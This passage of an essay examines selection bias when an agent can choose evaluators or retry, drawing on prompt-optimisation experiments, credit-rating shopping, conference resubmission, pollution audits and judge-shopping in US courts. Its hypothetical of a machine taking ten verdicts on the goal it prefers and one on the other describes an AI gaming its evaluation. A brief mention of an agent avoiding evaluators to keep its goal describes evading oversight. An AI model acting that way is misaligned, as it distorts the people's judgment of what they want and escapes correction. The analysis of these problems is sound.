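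Hu and Tang ran loops of this kind with small Qwen models, which rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. They also scored the results on 600 questions held out from the selection. After the first round, only 4–39% of rewrites were real improvements on the current instruction.

They compared the winner's measured and true advantage, using its lead over the average rewrite in its round. When 16 questions decided the winner, its lead on other questions was only 1–51% of its lead on those 16, depending on the model and task. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, the variance formula used above to correct a verdict predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points.

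In a pre-registered study, the final scores of loops that used 16 questions exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13–20 points, compared with 1–5 points for loops that used 256. Held-out accuracy sometimes improved too. On question classification, the smallest model gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256. But when a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, the scores of loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

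The steady decline in the calculation above did not appear in the pre-registered runs. On the banking task, loops with 16 questions ended 0.6 points below where they started, a difference well within chance, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. The loops reused the same questions, which may have prevented a steady decline. When questions are reused, an instruction accepted by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score.

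Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve whole runs. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### From items to evaluators

Landesberg, Khalaf and colleagues, and Hu and Tang all studied selection among answers or instructions scored by a fixed method. None of them let an agent choose among evaluators. Their results carry over to that case if the variance in true value between the options is set to zero, because every evaluator scores the same item.

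When the same item is resubmitted to different evaluators, none of a measured lead is real, however accurate the evaluators are. The rise and fall in true value that Khalaf and colleagues describe also disappears, because the item's true value stays the same while its verdict climbs. Selecting the best of *n* answers can be worth doing up to a point, but selecting among evaluators doesn't improve the item.

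A fresh verdict is a remedy only if it comes from a newly drawn evaluator, since a lenient evaluator would be lenient again. The agent must also be unable to discard the new verdict.

### When the best option still wins

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This might suggest that it is harmless as long as the best option still ranks first.

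Choosing the item with the highest verdict can still be right. If all the options share a prior and have independent errors of the same size, the Bayesian correction shrinks every verdict by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The manager can't make a better choice with the available information, and only has to expect less from the winner than its verdict suggests.

When some estimates have larger errors than others, choosing the highest can mean choosing a worse option. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box is labelled 50, with almost no error. The labels on the other nine have large random errors, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so someone who trusts the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50. Similarly,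 an agent that can choose the evaluator for each item can get a mediocre item selected by sending it to the most erratic evaluator.

The size of the verdict also matters when it has to clear a threshold. Suppose a fund supports only projects worth at least 2 points more than the average. In the example with ten items, the winner's verdict averages 2.18 but its true value averages 1.09, so the fund will often pay for a project it should have refused, even when that project is the best of the ten. If the agent has a single item and shops among evaluators, there are no other items to compare it with, so the inflated verdict affects only whether the item passes.

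A learner may also inflate the scores of some options more than others. Suppose a machine has to work out whether people want it to pursue medicine or banking, and medicine's true score is 1 point higher. With one verdict on each goal, each with an error variance of 1, it picks medicine 76% of the time. If it finds banking easier, and so keeps the best of ten verdicts on banking but accepts the first on medicine, it picks medicine only about 32% of the time. If it kept the best of ten for both, the inflation would cancel on average, and it would pick medicine about 89% of the time. But a machine that already prefers one goal has no reason to give both the same number of tries.

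## Economic models: can a reader who expects selection correct for it?

The highest of several verdicts misleads a reader who takes it at face value. A reader who knows that a seller asked two evaluators and published the higher score can correct for this by subtracting 0.56 standard deviations, the average gain from asking the second evaluator. Economists and computer scientists have modelled such corrections for credit ratings and academic conferences, where people can try again after a bad verdict.

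### What a correction requires

To subtract the right amount, the reader has to know both the number of draws and the spread of verdicts. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points but the reader assumes 1, the reader subtracts 0.56 points instead of 1.13, and the corrected score is still 0.56 points too high.

A reader who knows both facts can correct scores well. If a single verdict has a variance of 1, the higher of two independent, normally distributed verdicts on the same item has a variance of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. The corrected score is therefore more precise than a single verdict, though less precise than the average of the two, which has a variance of 0.5.

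Selection is harder to correct for when verdicts are pass-or-fail. Suppose half of all items are good, and evaluators independently pass 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones. An item that passes its only try has a 90% probability of being good. If the agent can try up to five times, nearly all good items and 41% of bad ones pass, so the probability falls to 71%. With unlimited tries, every item eventually passes, so a pass carries no information and no correction can raise the probability above the original 50%.

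The reader therefore needs at least an upper limit on the number of tries, and preferably an exact count. An item that failed twice and then passed has only a 10% chance of being good.

### When ratings become noisier than investors realise

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond or similar security is to pay what it promises. The issuer, who sells the security, usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many complex securities that later failed. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, ask whether ratings could have become inflated even if every agency was honest.

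In their model, an issuer has an asset with an uncertain payoff, and each of two agencies can produce an unbiased estimate of it. The issuer buys a first rating privately, decides whether to buy a second, and chooses what to publish. Investors then bid for the asset. They call an asset complex if its ratings contain more noise.

Hiding the lower rating makes the asset look more valuable, but publishing both makes it look less risky, and investors pay more for safety. The price equals the expected payoff minus a penalty proportional to the variance that remains. Suppose the payoff has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, each unit of remaining variance takes 2 off the price, and publishing is free. If the two ratings lie at their typical distances above and below 10, investors who take them at face value will pay the following prices:

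| Standard deviation of rating errors | Price with the higher rating only | Price with both ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.83 | 9.78 |
| 1 | 9.28 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 8.63 | 8.67 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 8.22 |

The issuer publishes both ratings when the standard deviation of their errors is between 0.70 and 2.84, and hides the lower rating otherwise. Above 2.84, the ratings are so far apart that publishing the lower one hurts the issuer more than the added certainty helps. Below 0.70, one precise rating already removes most of the risk, and the bias from hiding the other shrinks to zero as the errors do.

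Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation of the crisis depends on the upper threshold. Actual ratings vary around their typical values, so crossing it makes shopping more likely but not certain. At extreme levels of complexity the bias disappears again, because investors mostly ignore the ratings and issuers stop buying them.

The model assumes that investors do not correct for selection. Skreta and Veldkamp defend this assumption by pointing to how quickly the market changed. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are securities that pool many loans or bonds and divide the income into slices, some safer than others. Issuers sold less than $10 billion of structured-finance CDOs in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006. Investors were mostly used to simpler assets, whose ratings had little bias, and they needed a long record of payments and defaults on the new assets to discover that their ratings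 were more biased. An issuer who intends to shop for ratings can also gain by designing an asset that is harder to rate.

More competition between agencies makes the bias worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. With more agencies, an issuer who publishes only the best rating has more ratings to choose from. Competition may also lower the price of a rating, which encourages issuers to collect more.

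Making investors pay for ratings removes the bias. Investors who are allowed to hold only highly rated assets might welcome an inflated rating that lets them buy, but they would still base their bids on everything they know.

The danger is that nobody buys the rating. The analysis costs the agency the same however many customers it has. If it costs $1 million, a thousand buyers can share it for $1,000 each, but a single buyer has to pay the full million. An investor who expects no one else to buy will not buy either. Investors can also learn some of what a rating contains from the price that better-informed bidders will pay, which gives them another reason not to buy. If nobody buys, investors may be worse informed than they were with biased ratings. The risk is smaller when the buyers are large institutions that would each pay for a rating on their own.

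Skreta and Veldkamp also suggest having a single regulated agency rate every bond, which amounts to a fixed assignment. This would end shopping, but they warn that a regulated monopoly has little incentive to produce reliable ratings.

### When investors do not know how many ratings exist

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, drop the assumption that investors are naive. Their investors know how noisy ratings are and understand why an issuer might hide one. If investors can also see which agencies the issuer has hired, shopping disappears. They assume the worst about any rating that the issuer bought but did not publish, so an issuer with a good rating always publishes it. Economists call this unravelling. Skreta and Veldkamp expect the same result in their model if investors fully understand how issuers decide what to disclose.

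Unravelling fails when the issuer's contacts with agencies are secret, because investors can't tell whether the issuer is hiding a rating or never obtained one. In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's examples, a project costs 1 and returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four projects in ten are good, and each rating is right 90% of the time. After one high rating, the project has an 86% chance of being good and is worth 1.71. A high and a low rating cancel out, so the project is worth 0.80, less than it costs.

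An issuer whose first rating is high buys a second 68% of the time, and publishes only high ratings. Investors who see a single high rating can work out that there is a 31% chance of a hidden low one. They therefore pay

*0.69 × 1.71 + 0.31 × 0.80 = 1.43*

This price is right on average, so investors lose nothing. But it is too low for an issuer who bought only one rating and too high for one who is hiding another. An issuer hiding a rating can sell a project worth 0.80 for 1.43, and goes ahead despite knowing the project is likely to lose money. Projects with a single high rating fail 29% of the time, compared with 14% if issuers had nothing to hide.

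In this example, the issuer would have funded the same projects after one high rating. The waste comes from paying for a second rating and then ignoring it when it is low. Sangiorgi and Spatt also describe an equilibrium in which issuers retry after a low rating, and the extra ratings lead to more bad projects. Suppose good projects return 1.2 instead of 2, 80% of projects are good, ratings are right 95% of the time, and each rating costs 0.03. The average project is worth 0.96, so it should not go ahead without a favourable rating. A low rating followed by a high one leaves its value at 0.96. However, 94% of the projects with one published high rating got it on the first try, so investors will pay 1.17 for any of them. The issuer then funds a losing project that a single binding rating would have stopped.

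Secret contacts between issuers and rating agencies benefit the agencies. Secrecy makes a second rating more valuable to issuers, so agencies can charge more for it. Issuers end up worse off because they cannot commit to not shopping for ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that agencies free to choose between secret and public contacts would not settle on public ones.

Their remedy is to make issuers disclose every preliminary rating they receive. In the model, requiring issuers to disclose only their contacts with rating agencies would have the same effect, because investors would be suspicious of any withheld result and issuers would therefore reveal them all. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a disclosure rule for preliminary ratings in 2009 but did not adopt it, and its 2014 rules did not require this disclosure either. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. Skreta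 and Veldkamp point out that issuers can get informal advice instead of a rating, or alter an asset slightly so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies to it.

### What bond investors did

Investors in ordinary corporate bonds appear to correct somewhat for selection. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund (2019) estimated how favourably each agency tends to rate each firm. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that were lenient towards the issuer, especially when the bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often, but investors demanded higher yields on them.

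Investors can also compare an issuer-paid rating with ratings from agencies that investors pay. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that yields were higher on bonds that the issuer-paid agency rated more favorably than the investor-paid agencies did.

The evidence from complex securities is more mixed. If issuers hide bad ratings, securities with one published rating should turn out worse than those with two. As predicted, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that among CDOs backed by other securities, tranches with a single rating were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so this kind of shopping cannot easily explain most of the collapse.

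He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found a similar pattern in mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA. Securities with only one rating lost more than those with several, and their initial yields predicted the losses, which suggests that investors trusted a single rating less. By contrast, 93% of the AAA securities had two or three AAA-level assessments, and the agencies agreed 97% of the time.

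That agreement does not necessarily mean the ratings were sound. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 CDOs with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Investors demanded an extra 0.052 percentage points of yield on deals that only one of the two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P, had rated. That would be the right correction for rating shopping, but these deals were less likely to default. After controlling for the year and type of deal, their odds of default were only 0.28 times those of deals with both ratings. Single-rated deals made up 11% of the sample, however, and may have differed in other ways.

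Detailed records for 716 of the deals suggest an explanation. The two agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, yet the agencies usually gave AAA ratings to tranches of the same size. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically raised its own figure by about 7%. Moody's made smaller adjustments when S&P's model allowed the larger tranche. Deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, which would be surprising if the agencies had based the adjustments on good information that their models left out.

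An agency that knows its customers can go elsewhere may relax its verdict to keep them, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. In the verdict model, catering adds to the shared error *c*. Investors who knew exactly how many ratings an issuer had bought could still overpay, because both ratings were too high.

### How far a conference must raise its bar

A conference can correct for resubmission in advance by setting a stricter standard than it wants accepted papers to meet. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, calculate how much stricter it has to be.

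In the simplest case, an author knows the quality of their paper and chooses between a prestigious conference and a venue that accepts everything. Acceptance is worth *V* at the conference and 1 at the other venue. Each round of delay multiplies these values by *η*, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient authors. One reviewer gives a score equal to the paper's quality plus noise, and the conference accepts the paper if the score exceeds *τ*. A rejected author can submit again to a new reviewer.

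Let *P* be the chance of acceptance in each round. Rejection teaches these authors nothing about their papers, so anyone who submits once will keep submitting until the paper gets in. The value *W* of doing so satisfies

*W = PV + (1 − P)ηW*

The author is indifferent between the two venues when *W* = 1, which gives

*P = (1 − η)/(V − η)*

Let *θ* be the quality of a paper with exactly this chance. Authors submit every paper above *θ*, and the conference eventually accepts them all, so *θ* is the real bar. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the stated bar is higher than the real one by

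*τ − θ = σ Φ⁻¹[(V − 1)/(V − η)]*

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap. With *V* = 5 and *η* = 0.7, it is worth submitting a paper with only a 7% chance of acceptance in each round, and the gap is 1.48σ.

The conference can therefore get the real bar it wants by setting the stated bar 1.48σ higher. To do this, it needs to know how noisy its reviews are and how authors value acceptance and delay, but not how many good and bad papers they have written. The correction creates a lot of reviewing, because a paper at the real bar needs about 14 submissions on average and someone has to review it each time.

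Prestige, patience and noise all widen the gap. Doubling *V* to 10 raises it to 1.85σ, and raising *η* to 0.9 while *V* stays at 5 raises it to 1.97σ. Faster reviewing has the same effect as greater patience, because a rejected author then loses less time. The gap can be negative if the conference is barely more attractive than the alternative. With *η* = 0.7, this happens when *V* is below 1.3. The conference then has to set its stated bar below the quality it wants, or good authors will not submit.

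Accepting borderline papers the first time would not solve the problem, because lowering the stated bar also lowers the real one, and authors with weaker papers would start resubmitting. More accurate reviews help much more. In a version of the model where half the papers are good and each submission gets three reviews, raising the chance that a review is right from 60% to 70% cuts the average number of reviews per paper from almost 6.7 to 3.4.

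Limiting the number of submissions does not change which papers authors submit. An author rejected on the last permitted try moves to the other venue one round late, so that try is worthwhile if *PV* + (1 − *P*)*η* exceeds 1, which gives the same minimum *P* as before. But the limit stops some papers from getting in through repeated submission. With three tries, a paper at the real bar in the first example gets in about 20% of the time, while one at the stated bar gets in 88% of the time.

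Keeping past reviews reduces the advantage of getting a new reviewer. A paper at the real bar that has failed once still has a 7% chance of clearing the stated bar if only the new reviewer's score counts. If the conference averages the old and new scores, the chance falls below 2%, because the second score has to be high enough to make up for the first.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such a policy with authors who were unsure of their papers' quality and learned from the reviews. Papers were either good or bad, and authors could submit each one up to five times. Keeping earlier reviews raised the best achievable quality of the conference only slightly, compared with a fixed bar and no record of those reviews. The main benefit was that the conference needed fewer reviews for a given quality.

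The policies that achieved high quality tended to be strict in the first two rounds and more lenient later. Early strictness discourages authors who doubt their own papers, so the papers that return after several rejections tend to be good. However, the simulation fixed the standard for the last two rounds in advance, and Zhang and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as preliminary.

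## Evidence from pollution auditors and federal courts

The models of credit ratings and conferences predict that people who can choose an evaluator, or try again, will do so. The best test is to remove that option and see what changes. Economists ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, with factories that had been hiring their own pollution auditors. A federal court in Texas removed the option by changing its rules, after patent owners had sought out one judge in large numbers. Elsewhere in the United States, judges have caught lawyers dismissing a lawsuit and filing it again to get a different judge.

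### Factories that hire their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but the factory still chose the next firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they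 reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly chosen auditor it could not dismiss. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

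Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported 73% of airborne particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit, compared with 7% above it in the audits.

Across all pollutants, the researchers' estimates imply the following shares of readings within the limit:

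| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 |
| Random auditor, central pay and checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 |

The first gap is the basis for the finding that 29% of audits in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, so each firm can be compared with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. The difference across all firms was 15 points. The improvement therefore came mainly from firms changing what they reported, not from factories being assigned stricter firms. When the comparison also accounts for each factory's true pollution, fewer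 measurements are available, and the within-firm estimate could be due to chance.

Each evaluator's leniency was taken as given in the earlier proofs, but here it depended on who did the hiring. Auditors who needed clients had a reason to cater to them, as did the credit rating agencies that Griffin and colleagues studied. A random draw can remove a reason for catering, because a factory can no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring them, but it cannot correct the shared error that catering creates.

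### From honest reports to cleaner factories

About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference comes from a few comparison factories with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They think the high readings are genuine, because those factories also had records of violations and high readings on other measurements.

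Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear even from an honest auditor. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced a closure notice or the loss of their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for those at up to one and a half times the limit.

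Under both systems, about 30% of factories filed no audit in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories in the old system chose not to file, much like the agent that avoided both parents to keep its half-and-half goal. When they weighted the data to account for missing audits, the estimated fall in false compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because every factory in the new system got all the changes. Some evidence suggests that the other changes mattered. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although the researchers did not randomise the timing of that change. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at factories in the old system, perhaps because they now thought they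 could be checked there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned if there were no checks. Even with checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency, to win the next contract. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring has a reason to invent the readings, however auditors are assigned. This account is plausible, but testing it would require trying different parts of the reform on separate groups of factories, and the sample was too small for that.

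### A fixed judge and a choice of queue

The Texas case involves a single change to the assignment rule, so it better isolates the effect of choice. The United States has 94 federal district courts, and each decides how to divide cases among its judges. Most use some form of random draw, but many also split their territory into divisions, and a small division may have only one judge.

The Western District of Texas has seven divisions. From September 2018, the only district judge in its Waco division was Alan Albright, who heard every civil case filed there. Plaintiffs could decide whether to file in Waco, even though the rule looks like a fixed assignment because they could not change which judge it named. A patent owner can sue a company in any district where the company has a regular place of business, and the Western District includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices.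 The owner could therefore sue one of these companies in Waco, about 100 miles from Austin.

Albright, a former patent lawyer, publicly encouraged patent owners to file in Waco, which had been receiving about three patent cases per quarter. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) report in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that by 2021, one in four new US patent cases went there.

On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among twelve judges. Albright's share of these cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%, and patent filings in the district fell from 76 a month to 22. Ganglmair and colleagues estimated the drop in filings by comparing the district with other federal courts over the same period, so a nationwide decline in patent suits would not explain it. One prolific group of plaintiffs filed unusually many cases in June 2022,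 just before the change, but filings still fell by 48 a month when that group is excluded.

Their model of litigation explains why a smaller chance of getting Albright could make such a difference. Suppose a plaintiff who loses at trial may also lose the patent, and this is less likely with Albright than with other judges. The threat affects the price at which the two sides settle. The advantage of filing in Waco is then

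*a(1 − w)Ld/2*

where *a* is the chance of getting Albright, *w* the chance of winning at trial, *L* the cost to the plaintiff of losing the patent, and *d* the amount by which Albright reduces the risk of losing it after a defeat. The division by two reflects an assumption that both sides have equal bargaining power.

In the paper's illustration, *w* is 1/2, *L* is twice the prize for winning the case, and *d* is 1/8. Certain assignment to Albright is worth about 6% of the prize, and a one-in-ten chance is worth about 0.6%. For many plaintiffs, that chance would not outweigh the benefits of another court. The advantage is greatest for patents that are valuable but weak, and the patents that owners brought to Waco after the change did tend to show fewer signs of value or weakness.

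### What plaintiffs valued in the judge

The fall in filings shows that plaintiffs valued being able to choose their judge, but it doesn't show that they wanted a biased one. Albright had spent nearly two decades as an intellectual property lawyer, and someone with a strong patent might reasonably prefer a judge who knows the subject and works quickly. Letting plaintiffs choose also allows a judge to specialise, whereas a random draw among twelve judges sends most patent cases to judges who see them less often.

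The random draw made it possible to compare Albright with the other judges on similar cases. Albright scheduled trials 138 days earlier on average, or 212 days earlier after adjusting for when plaintiffs filed. The comparison covers only 27 cases and uses scheduled rather than actual trial dates.

A company facing a patent suit can ask an administrative board at the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the patent, a process that takes about 18 months. The board often declines if a trial will come first, and Albright's standard schedule put the trial at about 18 months. A busy company might welcome that early date as good service, but it could also protect a weak patent from review.

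Direct evidence that Albright favoured patent owners is weaker. Defendants in his 34 randomly assigned cases filed no motions to pause the case for such a review or to invalidate a patent for covering something that cannot be patented. Defendants before other judges filed about three of the first kind and four of the second in 164 cases. Ganglmair and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant. But if the motions had been spread across all the cases at random, there would be about a 57% chance that none of the first kind fell in Albright's cases, and a 47% chance for the second. Settlement rates were also similar, at 85% for Albright and 87% for the others, though settlement terms are usually secret.

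Helmers and Love acknowledge funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, which often face patent suits. The funding matters less for the fall in filings, which others can check in court records, than for the interpretation of why plaintiffs left. *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), a later version of the study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, reaches the same main conclusions.

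Another argument for local judges, unrelated to patents, is that assigning cases by area helps people in thinly populated places reach a court and gives them a judge with ties to their community. Shanor (2023) accepts this argument in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*. The proposal would therefore require a district-wide draw only when a plaintiff seeks an order with effects beyond the district. This would stop an advocacy group from choosing the local judge to block a national policy, while still letting a rancher with a local dispute go before that judge.

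### Leaving one queue for another

A random draw within one court leaves plaintiffs free to choose a different court. Through October 2023, though, Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear rise in suits filed elsewhere by the plaintiffs who had left Waco. This is somewhat surprising given earlier work by two of them, Helmers and Love. *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation* (2025) found that some of the cases in the influx to Waco would not otherwise have been filed, but estimated that about two-thirds were diverted from other courts. One would expect many of those to go elsewhere once Waco became less attractive.

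Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) suggests that many patent plaintiffs have since moved to another federal division in Texas, filing large numbers of cases in one of the country's busiest courts. Part of the Western District also became predictable again. Albright announced in April 2026 plans to step down at the end of August. *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* (Scherer, 2026) reports that a new assignment order in May made the district's Midland-Odessa division an option for plaintiffs who wanted to know their judge in advance.

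The Waco rule failed as a commitment because it fixed the judge only after the plaintiff had picked the queue. The same problem arises between districts whose judges differ in average leniency. If the average is +1 in one district and −1 in another, a plaintiff can gain two points on average by choosing where to file, even if each district draws judges fairly. To prevent this, the draw has to cover every queue the plaintiff can enter, or something other than the plaintiff's preference has to determine the queue.

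### Dismissing a case and filing it again

A plaintiff who draws an unwelcome judge may be able to draw another. Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff end a case without the judge's permission by filing a notice before the other side serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). The plaintiff can normally sue again after the first such dismissal, but a second notice on the same claim counts as a final decision against the plaintiff.

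A plaintiff may have ordinary reasons to use the rule, such as discovering that the evidence is weak or that the case belongs in another court. But a plaintiff usually learns the judge's name before the defendant has to answer, so the rule also offers a chance to reject the assigned judge.

The best-documented example began in April 2022, when Alabama made it a felony to give puberty blockers or hormones to transgender minors for gender transition. Two teams of lawyers sued to stop the law, one in the state's Northern District and one in its Middle District. On 15 April both cases went to Judge Liles Burke, and both teams dismissed them within two hours. One team gave up, while the other found new plaintiffs and filed again in the Middle District a few days later.

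The retry failed because the new case also went to Burke. Burke then granted the emergency order the lawyers had wanted, although they had believed their clients' chances with this judge were "slim to none". An agent that rejects an evaluator on reputation can be wrong about the verdict, and here the plaintiffs would have done better to accept the first assignment.

A panel of three judges found that eleven lawyers had engaged in judge-shopping, meaning attempts to influence which judge hears a case. In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three of them in *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. Two lawyers from the team that filed again received public reprimands for judge-shopping, and Burke removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The third, from the other team, received a reprimand and a $5,000 penalty for misleading the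 panel about a phone call to another judge's office. Burke did not sanction the other eight. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'* reports that, in Burke's view, the three had failed to accept responsibility or apologise sincerely.

The lawyers appealed, and two of them argued that the judges were trying to "rewrite" the federal rules (Maher, 2026, *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*). Rule 41 does not require a plaintiff to give a good reason for dismissing a case. Seven law professors supported the appeal, arguing that federal law does not forbid judge-shopping and that the sanctions could discourage lawyers from taking unpaid cases (Arnold, 2025, *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions*). Burke answered that a right to dismiss a case does not include a right to use dismissal to manipulate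 the assignment of judges.

The defence also depends partly on whether the first assignment was a fair draw. Boysen (2025) reports in *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told* that the lawyers said they had only wanted a randomly assigned judge, and that the judges defending the sanctions rejected this claim. Both original cases had reached Burke by reassignment after filing. Courts move cases for many legitimate reasons, but if a court can do so after the draw, plaintiffs have grounds to doubt that their judge was chosen by chance. A committed assignment has to bind the court as well as the plaintiff.

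### Suing the same sellers until a judge agrees

In another group of cases, owners of trademarks and patents sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, listing them in an attachment called Schedule A. One mass suit is cheaper than many separate ones, but the law limits when a plaintiff may join unrelated defendants. Some judges allow it freely and others hardly at all, so these plaintiffs have a more specific reason to prefer one judge over another.

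The plaintiff therefore has a strong reason to care which judge is drawn. If a third of a court's judges allowed mass suits, a plaintiff who could refile once and get a new random draw would raise the chance of getting such a judge from 33% to 56%. Many of the defendants are overseas sellers who never appear in court, so there is often nobody to object.

*Dongguan Deego*, a patent case in Illinois, shows how a plaintiff can use a second court. Judge Tharp asked the plaintiff to explain why it could sue all the sellers together, and the plaintiff instead dropped all but one. Tharp ordered it to mark any new suit against the others as related to the first, but the plaintiff sued ten of them in Pennsylvania without doing so. The Pennsylvania judge granted a temporary order against them before they could respond. When the sellers appeared, the judge sent their part of the case back to Tharp.

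The plaintiff's lawyers admitted that they had chosen Pennsylvania for its "favorable approach" to mass suits. In July 2025 Tharp permanently dismissed the claims against the ten sellers and awarded the sellers legal fees. Goldman quotes Tharp's order at length in *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping*. Goldman is a law professor who campaigns against these suits, so the judges' words are stronger evidence here than the commentary.

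The plaintiff in *Crimpit*, a Florida case, got a different judge by refiling. It sued 102 sellers in March 2025 and drew Judge Ruiz, who issued an order on 8 April setting requirements for such suits. A week later the plaintiff dismissed the case. On 18 April it filed an apparently identical complaint against the same 102 sellers in another division of the same district and drew Judge Dimitrouleas, who found that the plaintiff's lawyer had abused Rule 41 to go judge-shopping.

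The penalty was a $1,000 fine and a duty to tell the sellers about the ruling. But Dimitrouleas let the new case continue, so the plaintiff kept the judge it had obtained by refiling. Sending the case back to Ruiz would have removed that advantage. As Goldman points out in *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping*, the lawyer achieved the goal for $1,000 and some reputational damage. The fine comes to less than $10 per defendant, and it deters even less if courts miss most such cases. If they caught one in five, the expected fine would be $200.

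In *Marshall Amplification*, another Illinois case, Judge Blakey described plaintiffs who keep filing new cases against the same group of sellers until they reach a judge who accepts their argument for suing the sellers together. Blakey noted that a plaintiff with a good argument could have made it to the first judge and appealed if it lost. An appeal would have tested the first judge's decision against the law, whereas refiling only put the same question to a new judge. Blakey dismissed the case permanently in January 2026. In *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, Goldman considers the dismissal too mild because it carried no further penalty.

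These orders document the method in detail, but they can't show how common it is. Courts see only the attempts that someone notices, and those may be the clumsiest. A plaintiff that changed a few defendants and waited three months would be harder to catch than one that refiled an identical list within days. Tharp called forum shopping a "regrettable staple" of Schedule A cases, but that is an experienced judge's impression, and he also wrote that violations across several districts are hard to detect. Counting them would require matching the defendants in every dismissed case with those in later cases across all districts, including the sealed lists.

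### Sending the case back to the first judge

Many courts have related-case rules that send a new lawsuit to the judge who has, or had, a closely connected one. Their main purpose is efficiency, since that judge knows the facts. They also make refiling less useful, because a plaintiff who returns to the same judge can exploit only the noise in that judge's decisions. If the judge refuses all mass suits on principle, there is almost no noise to exploit, and a second filing gains almost nothing.

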